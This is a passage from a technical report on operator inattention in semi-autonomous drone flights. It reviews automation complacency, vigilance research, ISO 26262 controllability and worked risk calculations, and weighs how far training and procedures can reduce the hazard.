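# Operator inattention in semi-autonomous drone flight, and what training and policy can do about it

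## What a drone operator supervises, and how a lapse of attention causes harm

A semi-autonomous drone is an unmanned aircraft that flies a planned route or holds its position by itself, while a person, the operator, remains responsible for watching it and intervening. In this report, the firm or agency that runs the flights is the drone organisation, although European and British law call it the "operator". Surveyors, builders and power companies use these drones to photograph roofs, building fronts, pipelines and power lines.

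Operator inattention is any failure to watch the flight when it needs watching, whether because of a phone call, a wandering thought, tiredness or too much trust in the machine. It matters because the software cannot sense or correct some faults, and then only the operator can prevent a collision or a fall. The case for training and policy depends on what the operator has to watch and how much time a lapse uses up.

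### An automated survey flight

When a drone surveys a warehouse roof, the operator and the software divide the work. According to DJI's manual for its Matrice 400, a large commercial drone, the operator first marks the area on a map, and an app on the hand controller fills it with an S-shaped flight path (DJI, 2025). The operator then chooses the height, the speed and the overlap between photographs, which by default is 80 per cent along each line and 70 per cent between neighbouring lines. A separate setting fixes the height at which the drone will fly home, which is 100 metres unless the operator changes it. After a final checklist, the operator uploads the route and taps Start.

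| Stage | What the software does | What the operator watches | What the operator can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before take-off | Builds the route and transfers it to the drone | Battery charge, weather, clean sensors, buildings and trees nearby | Change the route or call off the flight |
| Take-off | Records the take-off point as "home", climbs to a safe height, flies to the start of the route | The prompt confirming the home point, obstacles overhead, people close by | Pause, take manual control, land |
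| Survey | Flies the lines and takes the photographs | Position, battery, wind, signal link, obstacles, people below, other aircraft | Pause, send the drone home, take manual control, land |
| Return | Plans a path home and flies it | Wires, branches and cranes on the way, remaining charge | Change the speed, or cancel the return and fly by hand |
| Landing | Checks the ground and hovers if it is unsuitable | People, vehicles and loose objects at the landing spot | Confirm the landing or steer to another spot |

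The controller's screen shows the drone's speed, height, distance from its home point, battery charge and remaining flight time, as well as wind and signal strength. It frames an obstacle in green, then orange, then red as the drone gets closer to it. A receiver on the drone picks up position broadcasts from crewed aircraft within 10 kilometres, but only if they have a suitable working transmitter, so the operator still has to look and listen for the rest. DJI tells operators to keep away from crowds.

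Some lapses do no harm because the software acts when the operator doesn't. If the battery has only enough charge left to reach home, the app starts a countdown and sends the drone back unless the operator cancels. If the operator cancels and flies on, the drone lands wherever it is once it has only enough charge left to descend. If the radio link fails, the drone returns automatically, provided the operator has chosen that setting. DJI's *Wayline Management*, a reference page for software developers, lists other events that can interrupt a route, including a detected obstacle, a weak GPS signal and the edge of a restricted zone.

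The software can miss other dangers, and DJI warns that the sensing system "cannot replace human control and judgment". The drone's cameras cannot accurately identify tower cranes, pylons or high-voltage lines, and its laser scanner and radar may miss dark wires less than 12 millimetres thick. A drone surveying power lines therefore flies close to objects that its cameras identify badly. Automatic return is also risky in poor light, because the drone flies straight home at the height the operator set beforehand and its obstacle sensing may not work. It could then hit a crane taller than that height.

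An operator's job is hardest when the drone can no longer determine its position. The pause button makes the drone brake and hover, but only while satellite positioning or the cameras work. If both fail, the drone switches to what DJI calls attitude mode, in which it can drift with the wind and no longer brakes or holds its position automatically. DJI instructs operators to land as soon as possible. An operator who has spent twenty minutes watching a screen must then fly by hand, without the pause button, which was the simplest way to stop the aircraft.

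Supervising a drone is harder beyond visual line of sight, where the operator cannot see the aircraft directly and depends on instruments and alerts. In *The unseen hand*, Marchbank quotes Alan Hobbs, a researcher at San Jose State University and NASA, as saying that remote pilots cannot smell smoke or feel the airframe shake in a storm. Hobbs adds that people monitor automation poorly when little is happening, and that a sudden emergency may then startle them.

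### The forms of inattention

*Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's observation that automation leaves an operator two kinds of task, monitoring and taking over. Most of the terms researchers use for inattention concern monitoring.

Distraction comes from something outside the task, such as a client's question or a ringing phone. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes mind wandering as the mind's tendency to think about matters unrelated to the task. It needs no outside event and can happen while the operator is looking at the screen. Fatigue is tiredness from lost sleep or long hours, and it weakens attention whatever the operator is thinking about. DJI lists fatigue alongside alcohol and dizziness among the reasons not to fly.

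Even a well-rested operator can suffer a vigilance decrement, becoming worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* links this decline to the job, which demands long attention to a system that rarely fails. Drone work can closely fit that description. People who control unmanned aircraft report significant boredom, according to Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*. But boredom and falling vigilance may be different states. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, a study of eye movements during supervision, treats withdrawal from the task and loss of vigilance separately.

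Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than its real chance of failure warrants, so that the operator misses failures or notices them late. Someone who has flown the same roof forty times without trouble may check the battery once in five minutes. Complacency can be present in the first minute of a flight, before any vigilance decrement develops.

Automation bias is a fault of judgement in which the operator relies on the system's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking the evidence themselves. For example, an operator might see a thin cable in the camera picture but let the drone fly on because the obstacle display is clear. This operator was looking in the right place but gave the display too much weight.

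The out-of-the-loop problem affects Bainbridge's other task, taking over. It occurs when someone who has only been watching a process has to take control and responds slowly or wrongly. Gouraud and colleagues trace it to complacency and vigilance decrement. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes how supervisors become less able to predict what the system will do, and may struggle to find the cause and choose the right action when it fails. Confusingly, the drone industry uses a similar phrase, "human out-of-the-loop", which Marchbank's interviewees apply to drones that fly without human intervention.

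A missed warning alone does not show which of these causes was responsible, and the remedy depends on the cause. A night's sleep will help a tired operator but do little for one who trusts the obstacle display too much.

### From lapse to collision

A lapse does harm through a sequence of events. A fault or a change arises: the wind picks up, a crane swings across the route, a person walks under the drone. The operator fails to notice, or notices late. They must then work out what is happening, choose a response and command the aircraft, and the aircraft needs time to respond. To avoid a collision, all of this has to fit into the time available:

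time to notice + time to understand + time to command + time for the aircraft to respond ≤ distance ÷ speed

For example, suppose a drone is flying at 10 metres per second towards a cable 60 metres ahead that its sensors have missed. The drone will reach the cable in 6 seconds, so all the steps needed to avoid a collision must fit within that time.

Part of that is already spoken for. FOCA's *How to apply for an operational authorization based on SORA*, guidance from the Swiss civil aviation office on a method of assessing drone risks, works through a multi-rotor drone at the same speed. It allows one second for reaction, during which the drone covers 10 metres, and then a stopping distance of

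v² ÷ (2g × tan θ) = 10² ÷ (2 × 9.81 × tan 45°) ≈ 5.1 metres

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and θ is the angle to which the drone tilts in order to brake. With these figures the drone must begin braking about 5.5 seconds after the start. Taking off the second for reaction leaves some 4.5 seconds to notice the cable and understand the danger. An operator who reads a message for five seconds looks up with 10 metres left, and the drone hits the cable at full speed just as the command takes effect.

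The margin shrinks quickly as speed rises, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. At 15 metres per second, the drone covers the same 60 metres in 4 seconds and needs about 11.5 metres to stop, which leaves the operator roughly 2.2 seconds to notice and understand the problem. These estimates are optimistic, because a heavy drone may brake less sharply than the formula assumes, and DJI notes that braking distance increases with altitude. The one second allowed for the operator to respond is also a planning figure, which suits a pilot who is ready to act better than a distracted one.

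Other dangers allow more time. FOCA assumes that an observer cannot spot another aircraft beyond about 3.7 kilometres, a distance that a light aeroplane approaching at 50 metres per second covers in 74 seconds. In FOCA's example procedure, the crew report the sighting within two seconds, the pilot checks it against a distance fixed in advance, and the drone then descends while the crew keep it in sight. A battery usually drains over minutes, with the countdown as a backup. Looking away for five seconds therefore does almost no harm while the battery runs down, but it can destroy the drone near a cable, and the operator seldom knows beforehand which danger the next few seconds will bring.

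### Secondary hazards and direct dangers

Operator inattention is a secondary hazard that arises from how people supervise the automation. The direct hazards are the aircraft's weight, spinning blades and battery. In *Ranges of Injury Risk Associated with Impact from Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), Campolettano, Bland and colleagues flew three commercial drones, weighing from 1.2 to 11 kilograms, into a crash-test dummy and also dropped them onto it. The estimated risk of serious injury was higher for heavier drones. It reached at most 11.6 per cent when the drones flew into the dummy, but exceeded 50 per cent in several of the drops.

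Small recreational drones also injure people. *Recreational Drone-Related Injuries in Children* counted 26 cases in a US injury-surveillance database. Eleven were cuts, and 15 affected the head or face. One child inhaled smoke.

Inattention makes such injuries more likely but doesn't change the force of the impact. A parachute, which FOCA lists among the ways to soften a crash, reduces that force whether or not anyone is watching. Safety specialists would call the parachute an engineering control, which is a measure built into the machine or the site. Automatic obstacle avoidance and a fenced landing area are also engineering controls. An administrative control changes what people do, through training, procedures, staffing or rest breaks.

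A secondary hazard's importance depends partly on exposure and controllability. Exposure is how often and for how long the hazardous situation exists, and how many people it puts at risk. A lapse over a busy pavement threatens passers-by, while one over an empty, fenced site threatens mainly the drone. Controllability is how much people can do to reduce the hazard.

### Workers who watch the drone

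Drones also distract people who aren't flying them. A roofer who turns to look at a passing drone may lose their footing even if the drone is working properly and its operator is alert. This hazard is separate from operator inattention because it endangers different people and needs different remedies, though reports on drone safety may list both under "distraction".

The main example is *Safety Challenges of UAV Integration in the Construction Industry* (Jeelani and Gheisari, 2022), a study for CPWR, the research and training arm of the North American building trades unions. The researchers built a virtual construction site and tested 153 participants in two experiments. In the first, 71 construction professionals, more than half of them with under a year's experience, did tasks on a roof, a ladder and a scaffold. They wore eye-tracking headsets and stood on real platforms and ladders. The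 researchers randomly assigned 35 of them to work with virtual drones flying around them and 36 to work without drones.

Jeelani and Gheisari conclude that drones reduce the attention workers give to their task, and the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health repeats this in its summary, *Key Findings from Research*. The measurements only weakly support this conclusion. Participants with drones looked at their task 124.6 times on average, compared with 131.8 times for those without, and spent 124 seconds looking at it, compared with 132. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.067 and p = 0.561). The group with drones did spend about 10 seconds looking at the drones.

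The second experiment produced a clearer result. Eighty-two construction management students counted the trips of a virtual worker carrying materials while a drone hovered at one of four distances. Those with the drone 25 feet away looked at it 27.5 times on average, and those with it 1.5 feet away looked 13.6 times, a statistically significant difference. Jeelani and Gheisari suggest, as a guess that needs further study, that a distant drone may arouse curiosity or seem to be watching people. The task was also a simple count, which is very different from laying a roof. Neither experiment found evidence that the drones caused significant psychological distress, and in the first, the average heart rate was lower among participants who had drones around them.

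## The argument that training and procedures can control the hazard

A drone organisation decides who flies, how long they fly without a break and what they must check before take-off. The argument that it can control operator inattention starts from this authority:

1. The hazard comes from what operators do, or fail to do, while the drone flies itself.
2. Employers and regulators can shape what operators do.
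3. Training and procedures can therefore reduce exposure to the hazard.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, even though it leaves open how large the reduction is. Employers can shape much of what operators do without being able to shape how well they notice a rare fault twenty minutes into a flight. A manager can ban phones at the controls and check that no one is holding one, but can't see whether an operator facing the screen is thinking about the drive home. The argument is therefore more convincing for distraction and fatigue, whose causes an employer can often remove, than for mind wandering or complacency.

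The opening premise also leaves out that inattention depends partly on the job. The engineers who automated the flight gave the operator the job of watching a drone that rarely needs help. A site manager can also reduce exposure without anyone paying more attention, by keeping people out from under the flight path.

### What safety bodies recommend

Howard, Murashov and Branche, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), wrote the 2017 commentary *Unmanned aerial vehicles in construction and worker safety* in their own names. They call adequate operator training essential and want a "competent person" at the controls, a term from US construction safety rules. Such an operator can recognise the hazards of flying at that particular site, especially those that endanger workers on the ground, and has the construction manager's authority to correct them promptly.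 This authority matters because an operator who sees a crew walk under the route may have no time to find a manager.

The commentary is about operators in general, not inattention. Howard and colleagues list operator error as a possible hazard, alongside unstable flying conditions and faulty equipment, but don't discuss why an operator might stop watching. They mention monotonous monitoring only when discussing the health of military drone pilots, who spend long shifts at a screen and may then have to fire weapons.

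*Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, a 2023 discussion paper published by the European Agency for Safety and Health at Work (EU-OSHA), recommends extensive training, but mainly for people who work around drones. They would use manuals, leaflets and signs to learn what the machines can do, and some might need a certificate. João Silva Sequeira of Lisbon University, who wrote the paper and whose views are not necessarily the agency's, thinks the right amount of training for operators depends on the aircraft. Operators of large drones may need a strong technical background, while compulsory training for small recreational drones may be as impractical as it would be for city cyclists.

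Sequeira comes closer to addressing inattention than the NIOSH commentary does. The paper warns that supervising drones may be less motivating than the work it replaces, and that fatigue may affect people who supervise many automated aircraft. It also suggests carefully scheduled working periods, though to relieve psychological pressure. None of its five recommendations deals with operators who stop watching.

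Namian, Khalid and colleagues (2021), in *Revealing Safety Risks of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Construction*, asked 54 construction experts to assess drone hazards. The top three risks were distraction, collisions with people and collisions with property, and the proposed remedies included qualified crew members. But "distraction" may include roofers distracted by the drone as well as inattentive operators, so the ranking is weak evidence about operators.

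Plioutsias, Karanikas and Chatzimihailidou would spread the responsibility more widely. In *Hazard Analysis and Safety Requirements for Small Drone Operations* (2017), they analysed how giving or omitting a command could make a small drone dangerous. They derived 70 safety requirements and divided them among the aviation authority, the manufacturer, the user and the drone's own automation. They thought existing protection relied too heavily on users' competence and on their vigilance in following rules.

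Plioutsias and colleagues also compared the requirements with the manuals of 19 popular models. The drones met between 21 and 79 per cent of the requirements for automation. Several of these requirements would help when nobody is watching, such as an audible alarm for a failure and an automatic landing after the drone has hovered too long without a command. However, the analysis omits boredom and misplaced trust from its reasons for poor operator performance, which include lack of knowledge, mental overload, emotional state and physical problems.

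These works support training for operators in general. They support the argument about inattention only if becoming more competent also makes operators more attentive, but an operator who knows every hazard on the site can still be reading a message when one appears.

### Control in advance and control in the moment

This gap is easy to miss because "controllable" has two meanings in safety work. A hazard is controllable in advance if management can reduce it before anything goes wrong, for example by fencing off the ground or limiting shift lengths. It is controllable in the moment if an operator can react in time to avert harm once something goes wrong.

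When car engineers talk about controlling a hazard, they mean controlling it as it happens. Their main safety standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctioning electronics in road vehicles (ISO, *Road vehicles*, 2018), so it applies to drones only by analogy. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes how engineers consider a malfunction in a particular driving situation and rate the result on three scales.

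| Term | What engineers ask | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How badly could the event injure someone? | S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries) |
| Exposure | How often does the driving situation arise? | E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently) |
| Controllability | Could the people involved avoid the harm by reacting in time? | C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control) |

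The three ratings determine how much engineers must do about each hazard, according to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). The standard defines controllability as the ability to avoid a specified harm through the timely reactions of the people involved, possibly with outside support, according to *Controllability* (2025) in the CCAM Taxonomy, a European glossary of automated driving. These people can include passengers and passers-by as well as the driver. A controllability rating of C2 means at least 90 per cent of drivers or other road users can usually avoid the harm, as Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* explains.

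These ratings assume an average driver in suitable condition. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) point out in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* that the ratings also assume the driver is attentive. This is reasonable in ordinary driving, because the person steering has to look at the road. But Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid (2020) warn in *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety* that automation may weaken a driver's ability to identify hazards, react and take back control.

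A high controllability rating can lower the safety level that the standard requires of the machine, while a car with no human ready to act at once needs stricter engineering, according to *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020). Someone who applied the same reasoning to drones might wrongly rate a fault as controllable because a person holds the controller, and then accept weaker sensors while relying on an operator who isn't looking.

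In the earlier example of a drone flying towards a cable that its sensors have missed, an operator who is watching may react in time, while one who is reading a message may look up too late. Inattention removes the operator's control in the moment, but the employer's control in advance, over training, shifts and the route, is the same in both cases. The employer's control is therefore no evidence that an operator will react in time.

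Management's precautions can also protect people when the operator can't control the drone. If a drone loses all power and drops, no operator can save it, but a fence can still keep people out from under it. To link management's precautions to the operator's control, the argument needs evidence that something management does before a flight makes operators notice more faults during it.

### A simple risk formula

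A short formula shows where each safety measure acts:

harm per flight hour = rate of events needing intervention × chance the operator misses them × chance a missed event hurts someone

An event here is a fault or change that the software won't handle. Missing an event includes noticing it too late or responding to it wrongly. Monkhouse and colleagues describe risk in the car standard similarly, as a function of how often a hazardous event occurs, how controllable it is and how severe the harm would be.

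As a rough starting point for the rate of events, the EU-OSHA paper gives one failure per 1,000 flight hours for drones in general, counting everything from minor to catastrophic failures. The true rate could be very different, and the same paper cites an average of about 33,000 hours between failures for commercial drones. Some failures also need no intervention, and some events that do, such as a crane swinging across the route, aren't failures of the drone.

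The other numbers are invented for illustration. If operators miss 20 per cent of events and 5 per cent of missed events hurt someone, a million flight hours would bring 1,000 events, 200 misses and 10 injuries.

| Situation | Events per million flight hours | Chance of a miss | Chance a missed event hurts someone | Injuries per million flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 20% | 5% | 10 |
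| Training halves the misses | 1,000 | 10% | 5% | 5 |
| Clear ground area | 1,000 | 20% | 1% | 2 |
| Software halves the events | 500 | 20% | 5% | 5 |
| Software halves the events, operators miss twice as many | 500 | 40% | 5% | 10 |
| Software halves the events, operators miss half of them | 500 | 50% | 5% | 12.5 |
| Events ten times rarer, operators miss all of them | 100 | 100% | 5% | 5 |

Training operators to monitor the flight and take over aims to reduce misses, a clear ground area makes a miss less harmful, and more reliable software makes events rarer. Because these factors multiply, combining measures reduces injuries further, and training and clear ground together would cut the 10 injuries to 1. Procedures can also act on more than one factor. For example, a rule requiring operators to set the return height above the tallest crane prevents some events, whether or not the operator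 watches the flight home.

More reliable software halves the injuries only if operators stay as watchful as before. If they check less because faults are rarer, and miss 40 per cent of events, the benefit disappears. If they miss 50 per cent, there are more injuries than before the software improved.

This effect has a limit. Operators who start out missing one event in five can become at most five times worse, because they would then be missing every event. Software that makes events more than five times rarer will reduce injuries even if operators stop watching, provided that the remaining events are no more dangerous than the ones it removed. That condition may fail if engineers automate the easy cases first and leave the hard ones to the operator.

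Greater reliability also reduces the benefit of training. At the starting rate of events, halving the misses prevents 5 injuries per million flight hours. If events were ten times rarer and operators still missed 20 per cent of them, halving the misses would prevent only 0.5 injuries per million flight hours.

A single average can mislead, because an operator may have seconds to avoid a hidden cable but minutes to respond to a draining battery. A drone organisation would do better to calculate the risk for each kind of event and add up the risks. Training that halves the number of missed battery warnings will hardly change the total if most injuries come from collisions.

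### The hierarchy of controls

Safety specialists commonly rank protective measures in a hierarchy of controls. In a drone survey of a roof, the first choice would be to eliminate the hazard, for example by photographing the roof from a taller building. Next come replacing the hazard with something less dangerous, such as a lighter drone; engineering controls, such as a parachute; administrative controls, such as operator training; and, last, personal protective equipment, such as helmets for workers.

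Critics of the argument can point out that training and procedures rank near the bottom of the hierarchy of controls. Unlike a fence, a rule protects people only when someone follows it. Inattention makes this weakness worse, because an operator whose mind has wandered can't obey an instruction to concentrate until they notice the lapse. The NIOSH commentary by Howard and colleagues is consistent with this ranking, since it discusses lighter structures and collision avoidance before training.

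Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of ‘human factors’* that the work people imagine when they write a procedure always differs from the work as others do it. A procedure might require the operator to watch the screen throughout, while the client expects the same person to answer questions about the photographs. Hollnagel and Dekker also cite evidence that breaking a rule can be safer than following it in unusual situations.

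However, they are just as critical of the belief that better design can replace people. Designers also have to imagine how the work will be done, and systems keep running partly because people adapt to what the designers missed. They use the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of the harm too little training can do. Two of the airliners crashed after software forced their noses down. The pilots hadn't known the software existed, and Boeing had insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no training for the new model.

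The hierarchy also gives the order in which an employer should try controls, but it doesn't measure how much each one achieves. A drone organisation that has bought the best available sensors still has to deal with wires too thin for them to detect. Engineering controls depend on procedures, since someone has to clean the sensors and put up the fence. The ranking is a good reason not to rely on training alone, but it doesn't show whether training reduces misses.

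### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

A more serious objection is that employers may be unable to shape this kind of attention at all. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about industrial plants where an operator watches an automated process and takes over when it fails. Drawing on earlier vigilance studies, she argued that even a highly motivated person can't effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. If she is right, orders and bonuses won't solve the problem, because a lack of motivation isn't what causes it.

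Bainbridge found weaknesses in the obvious remedies. An automatic alarm can detect rare faults, but someone has to notice when the alarm itself fails, and operators don't effectively monitor equipment that has worked well for a long time. An employer can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Creating extra computer failures to keep people alert would make them distrust the system.

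Taking over is difficult as well. Manual skills fade without practice, so even an experienced operator may lose them after a long time spent monitoring. Operators also need time to understand what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process. A drone operator responding to an alarm may have only a few seconds to do the same.

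Bainbridge still recommended training, through a short period of manual control in each shift or, where that is unrealistic, practice in a simulator. Because nobody can rehearse unknown faults, she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Her "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators rarely have to intervene.

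Most of this training prepares operators to take over, which addresses only part of the problem. Suppose operators fail to handle 20 of 100 events, 16 because they don't notice in time and 4 because they respond wrongly. Perfect training in taking over would prevent only the 4 wrong responses.

Defenders of the argument can reply that a drone flight can be much shorter than a shift in a control room. A survey of a single roof may be over within half an hour, and on longer jobs an employer can schedule breaks or change operators. These administrative controls limit how much attention the job demands, so they don't depend on telling people to concentrate harder. They work well against the vigilance decrement but poorly against complacency, which can be present from the first minute.

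Some events happen too fast for an operator to be a dependable safeguard. Bainbridge concluded that failures that develop within a few seconds require a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the process. For a cable that the drone's sensors can't detect, the equivalent is to plan a route well away from it. A written procedure can require this, which gives management control over the hazard but doesn't make the operator more attentive.

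### Findings that would support or refute the argument

The dispute is mainly about the chance that an operator will miss an automation failure. Laboratory experiments can show how high that chance is and what raises it, and the measured effects of training can show whether management can lower it.

The best support would come from a trial that randomly assigned operators to receive training or not. Both groups would then supervise long flights in which faults were rare and came without warning. The trained operators would have to miss fewer faults, and still do so months later, after many uneventful flights. A trial with a fault every few minutes would be less convincing, because frequent faults may keep people alert. Similar trials could test rest breaks or a second observer.

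Accident records from working drone organisations could help show whether training works, but a fall in injuries after a training programme wouldn't be enough, because clearer ground or better software might have caused it. The organisation would also need to record how many events arose and how many its operators caught.

The argument would be seriously weakened if trained, rested and motivated operators missed as many rare faults as everyone else. Procedures could still prevent incidents and keep people out of the way, but they wouldn't improve monitoring. The argument would also be weakened if accident investigations showed that an attentive operator could seldom have prevented the harm, because the hazard would then come mainly from the aircraft and better supervision would do little to reduce it. If training had a small but real effect, the argument would still be correct, though a drone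 organisation might do better to spend the money on a parachute.

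## Laboratory experiments on people monitoring reliable automation

Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective monitoring goes back to Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist who wanted to know why wartime radar operators missed enemy submarines late in a watch. In his clock test, people watched a pointer step round a plain dial once a second and responded whenever it took a double step. They did this for two hours and caught fewer double steps as time went on, with the largest drop between the first half-hour and the second.

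Mackworth measured the vigilance decrement in volunteers who had no machine to rely on. To study automation complacency, later researchers had to give a computer part of the monitoring and see whether people still checked it.

### Why watching is tiring

Grier (2003) points to evidence that watching is hard work, which counts against an obvious explanation for Mackworth's result, that the task is so dull that people stop thinking about it. People doing vigilance tasks report a substantial workload. As the watch goes on, they become more restless, tired and sleepy, their mood drops, and they get headaches. This fits the view that sustained attention drains a limited mental capacity. It also suggests that a drone operator who misses a warning after forty minutes may have been trying hard to concentrate.

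The decline can begin well before half an hour. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, cite a review in which people's performance at work fell within 5 to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding tasks. Among lifeguards, experience affected the decline but didn't remove it. Sharpe et al. also say that time on task explains most of the variation in performance, which is probably too strong because the statistic they use, partial eta squared, leaves out variation explained by other factors in an experiment.

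Sharpe and his co-authors suspect that attention has a biological limit that training can't raise much. Experienced meditators, who practise controlling their attention, still get worse over time on objective tests. In a sample of ten thousand people, even those at the best age for sustained attention got worse over time. Sharpe and his co-authors accept that this evidence isn't conclusive and that motivation can help a little. If they are right, though, a drone organisation would gain more by shortening watches than by teaching operators to endure long ones.

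### Automation alongside other work

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people did four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They tracked a moving target by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the engine for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch.

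For some participants, the automated routine caught a constant share of engine malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people with the changing one. Both groups had been working for the same time, so tiredness alone can't explain the difference. According to Gouraud and colleagues, people in this research caught over 70 per cent of malfunctions when they monitored the engine without automation, and far fewer when the routine monitored it and they had other tasks.

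In a second experiment, people had nothing to do except monitor. They detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

This work mainly compared steady with changing reliability, though people often cite it as proof that better automation makes operators careless. Some participants in the steady condition had automation that was consistently unreliable. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that addresses the effect of reliability more directly. People caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the task by hand. This supports the worry that more reliable drone software could lead operators to miss a larger share of faults, but it doesn't show how much larger.

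The 20-minute delay may have occurred because participants needed that long to learn how the routine behaved. An operator who knows a drone well from earlier flights might be complacent from the start of the next flight, although this experiment didn't test people with that much experience.

Repeated failures also remind people that the machine can fail. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman removed these reminders by having the automation fail only once. More participants caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes of a 30-minute session than in the last ten. This was true for a simple monitoring task and for a complex one done alongside other work. Participants who did only the complex task caught the failure equally well early and late.

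Perhaps a complex display gives an otherwise idle person enough to look at. If so, a drone operator's performance could depend heavily on the flight. An operator might stay attentive while checking wind, charge and distance from several buildings, but not during a long pass over an empty field. An operator answering a client's questions during the flight would be more like the participants who had other work. Because the machine failed only once, each participant had only one chance to catch or miss a fault, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for any one person's chance of missing a fault.

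### The attention account

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained these results mainly through attention. A person with several things to do favours the manual tasks, which stop if nobody does them, and neglects the automated task, which usually carries on. This explains why complacency was strong in people who were also tracking a target and absent in people who only monitored. Favouring the manual tasks may even be reasonable if the automation is very reliable.

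Eye-tracking experiments support the account. Merritt and her co-authors describe experiments in which people who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen showing the automated process. Other researchers moved that display to the centre, where people could hardly avoid seeing it, but complacency persisted. A drone manufacturer therefore can't count on fixing complacency by putting the battery gauge in the middle of the controller's screen.

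Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both experts and beginners and concluded that simple practice can't overcome it. They thought neither training nor instructions could prevent automation bias, which led people to overlook problems the machine hadn't flagged and to follow its wrong advice. This bias also affected experts and teams.

These experiments pose a serious problem for the claim that training can control inattention. Telling operators to check the camera picture for cables may not stop them from trusting a display that shows no obstacles, and a colleague added to help may trust it too. Logging more flight hours is also unlikely to cure complacency. But the conclusion about complacency applies to simple practice, so training that exposes people to automation failures may or may not work better. If competing work causes much of the problem, an employer can remove some of that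 work, for example by having someone else deal with the client.

### Whether a missed failure proves complacency

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the way researchers inferred complacency from missed failures. Someone with several displays to watch can't look at all of them at once, so even a perfect observer will miss things. They argued that to show complacency, researchers must show that the person looked less often than an ideal observer would have.

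A small invented example makes the point. An operator has other work to do and looks at an automated display every *T* minutes. Each look costs *c* points, because it interrupts the other work. Failures arrive at an average rate of λ per minute, and each minute that a failure goes unnoticed costs *L* points. A failure waits half an interval on average before the next look, so

cost per minute = c ÷ T + λ × L × T ÷ 2

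Looking more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

best interval T = √(2c ÷ (λ × L))

Suppose an operator loses 1 point for each check of the automation and 20 points for each minute a failure goes unnoticed. The best interval between checks is 1 minute if the automation fails every 10 minutes on average, and 10 minutes if it fails every 1,000 minutes. The table compares three operators watching the more reliable machine.

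| Looks at the display every | Cost of looking, per 1,000 minutes | Cost of late discovery | Total cost | Chance of finding a failure within 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 | 100% |
| 10 minutes | 100 | 100 | 200 | 20% |
| 60 minutes | 17 | 600 | 617 | 3% |

If an experimenter gave operators two minutes to report each failure, the operator who looked every ten minutes would miss four out of five, even though they had chosen the best interval. The operator who looked once an hour would miss only slightly more, but would be complacent because they looked far too seldom. Since counting misses barely distinguishes the two, a researcher also has to measure where they looked and decide what each look was worth.

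Delay can do much more harm on a drone flight, because the drone could hit someone. If it does 100 times as much, the best interval between looks falls from ten minutes to one. If looking also takes a hundredth as much away from other work, because the operator has almost none, the interval falls to six seconds. That is still longer than the roughly 4.5 seconds available to notice the cable in the earlier example. The formula also assumes that harm builds up steadily, so it suits a draining battery better than a cable. Moray and Inagaki's objection is therefore a better defense of an operator with several jobs than of one whose only job is to watch the drone.

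Bagheri and Jamieson tested the objection in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They built a model that assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. Unlike in the example above, the best pattern of looking in their model did not depend on how reliable the automation was. They then applied the model to data from earlier experiments.

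The results gave each side some support. People whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently than the others, so their poor performance wasn't simply a sensible response to reliable automation. But they became more efficient over time. Growing trust should have made them less efficient, and Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that the pattern was inconsistent with complacency as the cause. The participants may simply have been learning how to divide their attention. Parasuraman and colleagues' finding that constant reliability harms detection still holds, but their explanation that complacency is the cause is open to dispute.

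### Mind wandering during supervision

Both sides of that dispute treat attention largely as where people look, but an operator can look at a display while thinking about something else. Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler studied this problem in airline-style monitoring in their 2015 paper "Vigilance impossible". Gouraud and colleagues describe one of Casner and Schooler's experiments, in which pilots flew the approach to an airport in a simulator, passing beacons at set altitudes and reporting their position to a controller. At intervals, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about.

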